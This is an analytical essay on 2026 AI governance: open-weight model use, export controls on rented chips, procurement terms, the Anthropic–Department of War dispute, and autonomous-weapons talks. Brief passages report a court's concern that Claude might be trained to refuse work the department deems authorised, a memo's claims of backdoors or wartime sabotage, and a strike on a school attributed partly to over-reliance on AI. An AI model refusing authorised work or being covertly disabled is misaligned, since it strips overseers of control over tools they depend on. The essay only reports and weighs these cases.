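Nobody knows what share of AI use involves open-weight models, because private copies leave no public record. The best figures come from companies that run models for others. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, which advocates for open models. Mozilla counted use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text there had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight.

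Closed providers, however, took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. That figure is a year older, and open models are much cheaper to use. OpenRouter's data also exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they don't represent the whole market.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) every day. That is twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, but OpenAI's volume may have grown since then.

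These figures at least suggest that many people use open models on someone else's machines. Few of them could run the largest ones themselves. According to Tom's Hardware, Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses 64 or more specialised chips. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below. Anyone can download the weights, but much of the use still goes through hosts like Fireworks, which have accounts and can keep logs, like the provider of a closed model.

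Supporters of channel rules are right that large-scale use needs computing power. Someone who wants to run thousands of copies of Kimi K3 has to buy or rent a lot of equipment. But this protection weakens with time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

Computing costs also do little to stop a criminal who wants to break into a single company. The evaluation company Vals compared a DeepSeek model with a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol that only approved customers could use. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's model achieved about 81% of its objectives in simulated company networks and DeepSeek's achieved 73%. An attempt with DeepSeek's model cost $2 or $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's.

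### The 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025, under President Biden, the US Commerce Department issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It limited chip exports and required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, starting at those trained with 10²⁶ operations. It did not cover published weights.

The exemption followed the old principle that export rules generally stop applying to technology or software once anyone may obtain it without restriction. A physicist, for example, can publish a paper without checking whether foreigners will read it. The department also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. It exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones too, since a foreign buyer who was refused a licence could download a better open one.

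This protected research well. An American university could publish a model for other scientists to check, and its foreign students could work on the published weights. But it also left a gap, because Heron's developer might have needed a licence to send the weights to one bank in Brazil but not to post them online, where that bank and any foreign army could download them.

Even a willing government would have found it difficult to close the gap. The strongest open models are now Chinese, and American law can't stop Z.ai from publishing a model in Beijing. A ban on American releases would remove models like Amazon Ergo, which trails Kimi K3.1 Pro, and American researchers would lose access to them too.

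The rule never had much effect. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, though it never formally removed it. If a later government revived the control unchanged, it would not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026, which, according to Anthropic, fell below the threshold.

The White House's voluntary framework also leaves out open models, but the case for doing so is weaker than it was in January 2025. The department judged the risks and benefits before any open model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Even so, an American review would not cover the models that worry American officials most.

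### Distillation and theft

Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones by training the small model on the large one's answers. The dispute is about rivals who distil a developer's models without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic made the largest public claim about the scale of distillation. It said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That count does not measure how much the developers' models improved as a result. Many people in the industry credit distillation for much of China's recent progress, according to Tom's Hardware, though several leading Chinese laboratories deny it.

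Companies have responded by making copying harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and developers now hide much of the reasoning a model produces before it answers. Tom's Hardware cites a report that this is causing DeepSeek difficulties. If so, limits on access can lengthen the gap that benefits defenders. In the hospital example, a nine-month gap would leave two months to spare. A model that only a few dozen trusted partners can use is also harder to distil than one with millions of customers.

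Officials have to decide how long a gap they want. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington who favoured stricter export controls and measures against distillation how far ahead of China the United States should be. Nobody had a clear answer, and she concludes that in practice it is always "the larger, the better". A government that wants a lead for its own sake has no point at which to stop, whereas one that wants time to defend software can aim for roughly the time needed to find vulnerabilities, fix them and install the patches.

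Theft is publicly reported less often, but it gives the thief the actual model instead of an imitation. Meta had shared LLaMA with approved researchers before the weights leaked in 2023. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders, so each ministry or bank that receives a copy is another place the weights could be stolen from.

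Prosecutors can punish theft after it happens. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. The files he stole concerned Google's AI chips and supercomputers, not model weights. Other thefts may have gone unnoticed or unreported.

Some laws also try to prevent theft, since API restrictions can't work if someone can steal the model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain publicly how they secure weights they have not released. That duty applies before any customer is involved, so it is an exception to the idea that rules should begin at release, though it hardly interferes with research.

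### Liability for running a copy

Supporters of use-based rules reply that the law can still punish whoever uses a copied model. This is largely right for ordinary businesses. If a Paris bank uses a downloaded model to assess loan applications, the EU AI Act applies to the bank much as it would with a hosted model. Revolut, a European online bank, moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews. Regulators can find Revolut, and it has the money to pay a fine.

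Liability deters a criminal much less. Someone who uses a downloaded model to break into a hospital is already committing a crime, and a further penalty for misusing AI would add little. The police also have to identify the attacker without the account details and request logs that OpenAI has used to expose influence campaigns. The attacker may also live in a country that won't cooperate. If the model is too large for the attacker's own machines, the best evidence may be in the records of the company that rented out the chips.

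## Restricting rented computing power

A cloud company can see from its billing records which accounts rent its chips. The chips themselves can also be tracked, because few companies make the most powerful ones, customs officers count the shipments, and they are housed in large buildings that need a great deal of electricity. Lamberth and Scharre, writing about treaties, valued chips as a point of control for much the same reason.

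Outsiders cannot see how an operator divides a data centre among its customers, so a rule on rented computing power depends on the operator's records and on an official who can demand them. The United States has had such a rule for data centres outside its borders since November 19, 2026.

### When renting was not an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It tightened the limits a year later with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

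In an advisory opinion on cloud computing, BIS (2009) decided that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS (2014) took the same position on software that customers use online without downloading it.

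That was sensible when the typical customer wanted to store files or run a payroll, but it fits AI chips badly. The United States restricts those chips because of the models people can train and run on them, and a laboratory can train and run the same models on rented chips as on chips it owns.

The Chinese AI company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to China. According to the article, some of the chips may also have gone on to China illegally, so the import figures don't show how much computing power was rented.

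### What the new rule requires

The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mainly restricts the supply of chips to data centres. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides or will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to covered companies. US export rules measure chip speed by total processing performance (TPP), and aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips concerned.

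A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of about two dozen countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary is therefore covered. BIS had already confirmed in May 2026 that its controls on buying chips applied to such subsidiaries wherever they were (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

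The data centre's operator also needs a licence if it starts renting more than the threshold amount of computing power to a covered company after the chips arrive. BIS treats the change of use as a new "transfer" of the chips, even though nobody has moved them. This applies whether or not the operator took part in the original purchase. WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies.

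The threshold also applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid it by putting half of a customer's chips in another building on the same network. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes linked data centers as sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data.

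Know-your-customer rules require the chip supplier to find out how the data centre checks its own customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) concludes that customer checks by data centres are now "effectively mandatory". A supplier that ships without a licence must also tell the buyer in writing about the threshold and the need for a licence if the use changes.

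Data centres that were already renting out a "significant" volume of computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that the operator must have obtained the licence by then, not just applied for it.

Under a separate requirement, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips for any purpose to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. This requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier reports the shipments every month. An American cloud company can therefore still get chips for its data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but it needs one under the other control if it will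 rent too many of them to a Chinese customer.

BIS also used the rule to repeal the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its control on model weights.

### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

National Law Review gives the formula in words. In symbols it is

TPP = 2 × M × b

where M is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. Many chips work about half as fast when the numbers are twice as long, so TPP comes out much the same either way.

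For Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, National Law Review calculates a TPP of 15,832 from the manufacturer's performance figures. That corresponds to about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second with 8-bit numbers (2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832). The limit of 12,000,000 TPP divided by 15,832 is 757.96, so a customer passes it with its 758th H100. With the newer B300, at about 54,000 TPP each, it takes 223 chips.

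WilmerHale call the threshold "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold.

The threshold is also very small next to a frontier training cluster. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a TPP of about 1.58 billion, or 132 times the threshold. A laboratory that rented exactly 12 million TPP and trained with 16-bit numbers would have a peak speed of 750,000 trillion operations a second (12 million divided by 16). If the chips achieved 40% of that in practice, they would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would take nearly 13 months, and one of 10²⁶ would take more than ten years. The cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish the larger run in about a month.

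A laboratory that stays under the limit can therefore hardly train a very large model from scratch on those chips, but it can still run experiments, adapt an existing model, or serve customers. Mozilla recommends a setup of 64 or more chips for Kimi K3, so if those were H100s, 757 of them could run eleven copies of the model.

Enforcing the threshold also depends heavily on paperwork. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 758 of them draw roughly one megawatt. According to National Law Review, BIS guidance from May 2025 told exporters to pay attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. A satellite might find a building of that size, but it couldn't find a one-megawatt customer inside it. The operator could find that customer from its billing records, because renting 758 chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $13 million a year. A customer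 that large is easier to investigate than one of the millions of people who use a chatbot.

The table applies the main control to a Finnish data centre with 5,000 H100s. Finland is not one of the five added countries.

| What covered companies rent | Aggregate TPP | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| One Chinese laboratory rents 757 chips | 11,984,824 | No |
| It rents one more | 12,000,656 | Yes |
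| It rents 400 there and 400 at a linked site in Sweden | 12,665,600 | Yes |
| Three unrelated Chinese companies rent 300 each | 14,248,800 | Unclear |
| A Chinese retailer rents 2,000, only to recommend products | 31,664,000 | Probably not, if the supplier reports it |

If the laboratory rented the 758 chips in Virginia instead, the rule would not apply. National Law Review explains that the rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, and chips installed in the United States have not been exported.

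### Does the rule leave research alone?

Most researchers outside the covered countries, such as those at an American university or a French startup, can rent as many chips as they like for their own work.

The rule restricts research by Chinese laboratories as well as deployment, as BIS intended. Its summary says that the restrictions will undermine the ability of companies in countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. The control depends on how much computing power a laboratory rents, so it applies equally to training a new model, testing an old one for dangerous behaviour and answering customers' questions. BIS justifies it by pointing to computing power that can be used for "training or running of advanced SI models". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which American regulations now use in place of "AI".) The rule has no exemption for research. The main control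 refers to "companies", so a Chinese university might argue that it is not covered, but the explanation published with the rule also uses the broader word "entity".

The rule also covers some research by people in other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the rule applies to a customer from another country who is training models for a Chinese company, "participating in the training" of them, or providing models to it. Suppose a French startup and a Chinese carmaker jointly train a driving model on 1,000 rented H100s in Finland, and only the startup is named on the contract. The data centre may still need a licence because the work is also for the carmaker.

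Serving customers can have the same effect. Suppose Heron's developer rents chips in Finland for its API, and the carmaker's German subsidiary is one of its customers. The developer is now providing a model to a covered company. Whether the data centre needs a licence depends on how much of the computing power is for the carmaker, which is hard to measure when the same chips serve thousands of customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that companies will have to devise their own way of measuring it.

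BIS would have had difficulty restricting only training or only service to customers. An operator can often guess which of the two a customer is doing, because a large training run keeps its chips busy day and night, while demand for a chatbot rises and falls with its users' waking hours. But during post-training the model also answers huge numbers of questions, so many of the chips are running the model, as they would be when serving customers. A rule that exempted either activity would also give customers a reason to disguise the restricted activity as the exempt one.

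BIS did make one distinction by use. The licence requirement does not apply to computing power provided only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. According to Legal 500, the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things, and any system that generates text, images, video or software is excluded. Anyone relying on the exception must send BIS the customer's name, the TPP provided and an account of the checks.

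The exception shows that a compute rule can spare a harmless use if the drafters can describe it narrowly and someone vouches for it. It also shows why BIS didn't do this more often, since the retailer in the table has enough chips to train a language model at night, when few people are shopping, and an operator that doesn't look at what its customers compute would not notice. The exception may last only 90 days. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points to another passage published with the rule, under which operators serving recommender systems need a licence after that period.

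### Split orders and intermediaries

The easiest way to avoid a threshold is to split the rental among several customers who each stay below it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether an operator must add together the access of separate covered customers, such as the three companies in the table. If it doesn't have to, a Chinese laboratory could ask two friendly companies to rent chips on its behalf.

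A laboratory could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. Its 7,000 chips would have more than nine times the threshold's computing power, yet every operator could truthfully report that its own rental was under the limit. Using the chips together for one training run would be difficult because they would have to exchange data constantly, and an official might argue that such a run linked the data centres. The separation would hardly matter for running finished models or many small experiments. No single operator would know the laboratory's total. BIS might work it out by comparing their records, but customers below the threshold don't trigger a licence application that would bring them to its attention.

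Intermediaries are a harder problem. A Malaysian data centre operator may rent chips to a Singapore reseller, which rents them to a software company, which works for a laboratory in Beijing. The operator knows only the reseller. Katten advise operators to write contracts that ban resale to restricted companies and let the operator audit customers and cut them off. These terms are sensible, but they achieve little if the operator never audits its customers, and an operator with unused capacity has a reason not to look closely.

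The presumption of knowledge makes it risky for a supplier to sell to a customer that doesn't disclose its ownership. It is less effective against customers that lie, because the supplier can show an inspector a plausible statement of ownership even if it is false. If a customer honestly says it doesn't know who owns it, the supplier has to stop the sale.

BIS is also pressuring governments. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists possible consequences for a country that tolerates evasion, including import restrictions and new licence requirements. Local authorities can collect facts that BIS can't easily get from Washington. In November, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips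 Abroad* (2026). Authorities could use these figures to find a data centre with more chips than its known customers need, but not to identify who is using the extra chips.

### Does BIS have the authority?

The rule is easier to defend as an export control than the June letter that cut off access to Anthropic's models. The letter treated a model's answers as exports, while the rule is based on shipping chips abroad, which is plainly an export. Making a new shipment conditional on how the buyer will use the chips is ordinary export control.

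BIS's authority over chips that are already abroad is more doubtful. When an operator in Finland changes customers, the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner. To treat the change of customer as a transfer, BIS has to regulate what looks like a service that it had long said it did not regulate. The law firm WilmerHale questions whether existing law allows every part of the rule. It adds that BIS had supported a bill to give the agency power over remote access, apparently because BIS thought it needed new legislation.

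BIS also says that part of the restriction is not new. Its 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now says this always covered chips in other countries if a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the data centre's computing power. It wants companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past deals "contestable", and National Law Review mocks them at length. BIS could reply that its older opinions addressed cloud services in general, not chips bought specifically for a Chinese user. That reading is possible, but operators who relied on the opinions had little warning of it.

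The bill that BIS supported, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives in January 2026. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* names two Republicans and two Democrats as sponsors of the Senate version. The Senate had not passed the bill when the new rule came out. If it doesn't before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

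The act would settle the argument about authority. It also aims to cover some foreign access to chips inside the United States, which the November rule leaves out, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. That gap is odd, because American officials could inspect a data centre in Virginia much more easily than one in Malaysia.

Even if a court struck down the part about existing chips, BIS would keep considerable influence, because operators need new chips every few years and BIS could refuse licences to those that had not complied. An operator might therefore comply with a requirement that it thought it could defeat in court.

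### Objections and early effects

Much of the published criticism comes from law firms that advise the affected companies and have some interest in making compliance sound difficult, but their specific complaints are serious. The rule uses the phrase "significant volume" for existing customers without defining it. It also requires operators to have information about their customers' customers that current contracts don't entitle them to request. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that a data centre may lose the income it needs to repay its debts if it can't get a licence to serve an important customer. However, Katten expect that data centres in places like Europe can mostly operate as before if they have ordinary customers.

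American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* objected that the Remote Access Security Act would probably limit AI development in the United States as well as abroad. That objection applies less to the November rule, which does not cover American data centres, though American companies could lose Chinese customers overseas.

The government's policy on selling chips to China is harder to reconcile with the rule. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the United States has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, which increases the number of powerful chips there. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100. An operator can cut off a customer who rents an H200 in Finland, but nobody can cut off a customer who owns one in Shanghai. If the aim is to limit what Chinese laboratories can train, renting seems safer to allow than selling. BIS may be divided about the rule, or at least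 may not be its author. BIS (2026) described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

Two weeks after the rule took effect, there was little evidence of its results. The forecast in Tom's Hardware that Chinese models could fall nine months behind assumes both tighter limits on rented chips and better defences against copying, so it does not estimate the effect of the rule alone.

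If the rule does slow Chinese laboratories down, restrictions on hosted models would give defenders a longer head start. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the closed models when it came out, and an open model falls further behind every day until a better one replaces it. If its successor took six months, the gap would reach about eight months just before the release. If it took a year, the gap would reach about fourteen months, unless another developer published a stronger model first.

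The practical effect depends on BIS, which will decide licence applications case by case. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) takes this to mean that BIS is open to granting licences, but notes that BIS has not said what factors it will consider. Chinese laboratories may therefore keep access to many of the chips they rent, under conditions that would at least let BIS identify the users.

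## Government and military purchasing

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it, and as large customers they can set conditions without passing a law. Purchase terms matter most for armed forces, because legislators often exempt them from AI rules.

A government buyer may want fewer limits on AI than the developer does. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used its buying power to try to remove two restrictions that Anthropic wanted to keep.

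### How a purchase works as regulation

Suppose the defence ministry that buys Heron in September wants the model to protect its secrets and never choose a target without an officer's approval. The ministry can press for both requirements at six steps.

| Step | What the ministry does | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Tender conditions | Announces what a model must do to be considered | Companies that choose to bid |
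| Contract terms | Agrees on permitted uses, data protection and reporting | The ministry and the supplier; subcontractors only if the supplier passes the duties on |
| Acceptance test | Tries the model before approving it | The supplier, for the version tested |
| Audit | Checks records and performance during the contract | Usually the supplier |
| Termination | Ends the contract | That supplier, for that contract |
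| Exclusion | Refuses to buy from the supplier and may stop contractors from using its products | The supplier, and contractors in the work the ban covers |

A company that doesn't sell to the ministry can ignore all six steps. They also suit some aims better than others. An auditor can check where the supplier stores the ministry's data. But the rule on targets depends on the ministry's own officers, who may approve Heron's suggestions without reading them, and a supplier rarely has the right to audit its customer.

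### The US rules for civilian agencies

In memo M-25-22, issued in April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to put certain terms in their AI contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, based a standard clause on that guidance, as *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) explains. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026.

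The General Services Administration's final rule on large language model procurements applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data will go directly into the model or come out of it, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The rule generally does not cover contractors that use a model only for their own office work.

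MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* lists the contractor's main duties. The contractor must give the government reasonable means to oversee the model, intervene, and trace what it did. The contractor must also report a material violation within 72 hours of learning of it, and may not train models on government data unless the contract expressly allows it. If the model works in several steps, officials must be able to see a summary of the steps it recorded, but the contractor need not explain the model's internal reasoning.

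The government may also run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend the model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. If the government ends a contract because the contractor is at fault, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing the system only up to 25% of the affected order.

The contractor may not have built the model. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that a contractor can be responsible for a model it doesn't control, and may depend on the developer to report changes and security incidents. Duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. If a contractor downloaded Heron and ran it on its own machines, most of the duties would therefore fall on the contractor, not Heron's developer.

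These are useful protections for the government's data, but they do little to limit what a developer builds or how its staff use it.

An earlier draft, from March 2026, was more favourable to the government. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* describes an irrevocable licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose", which would have overridden suppliers' safety policies. The GSA pulled back from that licence in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The defence department had already adopted a similar requirement for its own contracts.

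### Anthropic's two limits

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used a special version, Claude Gov. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

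Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its public terms, allowing offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The department's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks people without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means to enforce these terms.

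In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to remove most restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

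The department objected to a supplier having a say in military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. An army has good reason to refuse to make such calls in the middle of an operation. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may decline the government's business but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a critical product.

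That is a strong argument for choosing another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help the department do so. Hegseth instead gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would name the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

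Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic’s technology", giving departments such as defence six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

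### Two courts, two results

The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, by two votes to one (September 25) |
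| Practical effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business | Lets the department remove Claude and keep it out of contractors' defence work |

Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The department justified the designation solely with a four-page memo in which Michael warned of hidden backdoors and of Anthropic disabling Claude during a war. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could reach a deployed model, and argued instead that the company might sabotage an update. Lin noted that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. She left the department free to stop buying from Anthropic.

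The Washington court asked a different question, because the 2018 act did not require it to find a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Katsas thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design a future Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised.

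Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that is open about the limits it enforces does not pose the kind of risk that lets the government exclude it, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading seems closer to the purpose of a law against sabotage, since saboteurs usually hide their plans. If the majority is right, sellers must choose between limits written only into the contract, which are hard to enforce, and limits trained into the model, which stay with the weights but may give the government grounds to exclude the company.

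The Washington ruling is not final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will grant the rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) warns that, until then, contractors that use Claude in defence work risk breaching their contracts.

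### What the law allows an army to do

A contract that allows "all lawful uses" is only as strict as the law, and American law does not ban autonomous weapons. The main rule is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each strike, and a commander may satisfy the directive by deciding where and when to launch a weapon and against what kind of target.

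The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. It therefore covers development, which few rules on deployment do. It exempts some weapons, such as certain defensive systems that a person supervises, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Because the directive applies to weapons, software that only recommends targets to an officer would probably not need the review. The directive is internal policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress.

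Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private company. The reasons given in the Act's preamble are that national security is the member states' responsibility and that international law is the better place for rules on war.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If Heron's developer builds a targeting system for a European army, that system and the army's use of it are outside the Act, but Heron as sold to hospitals is still covered. If the army later passes the targeting system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to it. The developer must also keep assessing Heron's risks despite its military sales, because its duties for a model already on the European market continue.

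### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that these weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. They do not have to use AI, and remotely piloted drones do not count as autonomous weapons. The laws of war, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, already apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically.

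The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that includes a ban on blinding lasers. Its members held a five-day review conference in Geneva that ended early on November 21, 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. By midweek, 98 states supported one, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan and that a single objection is enough to block a decision.

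The conference settled for a compromise, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN committee vote in October.

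The experts can build on elements of a possible instrument that they agreed on before the conference. But no army has accepted a new limit, and the opponents can block a binding text again in 2028. Supporters could write a treaty in another forum without them, as governments did for landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave out much of the military AI it was meant to control.

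### Who knew what about Maven?

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, 2026, the day after Trump's ban. The American military used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps officers find and choose targets. Maven reportedly ran Claude, which the six-month phase-out would have allowed.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) says Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The department had not released its findings by November 26.

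The public therefore knew a lot about the result but very little about its cause. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" and said people made the final decisions. Outsiders can't judge how much review those decisions involved, because the military's statement would be true whether an officer spent ten seconds or an hour on a target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average, but many officers may have worked at once, and they may have studied some targets for months.

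Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Palantir probably knows far more about Maven than the public does, but it has a strong interest in clearing its software, and outsiders cannot check its claim without the military's records. The reported lack of evidence therefore means little while the findings are secret.

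Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). His claim is believable because Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the department's requests to Claude. Claude Gov records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot see the scores either.

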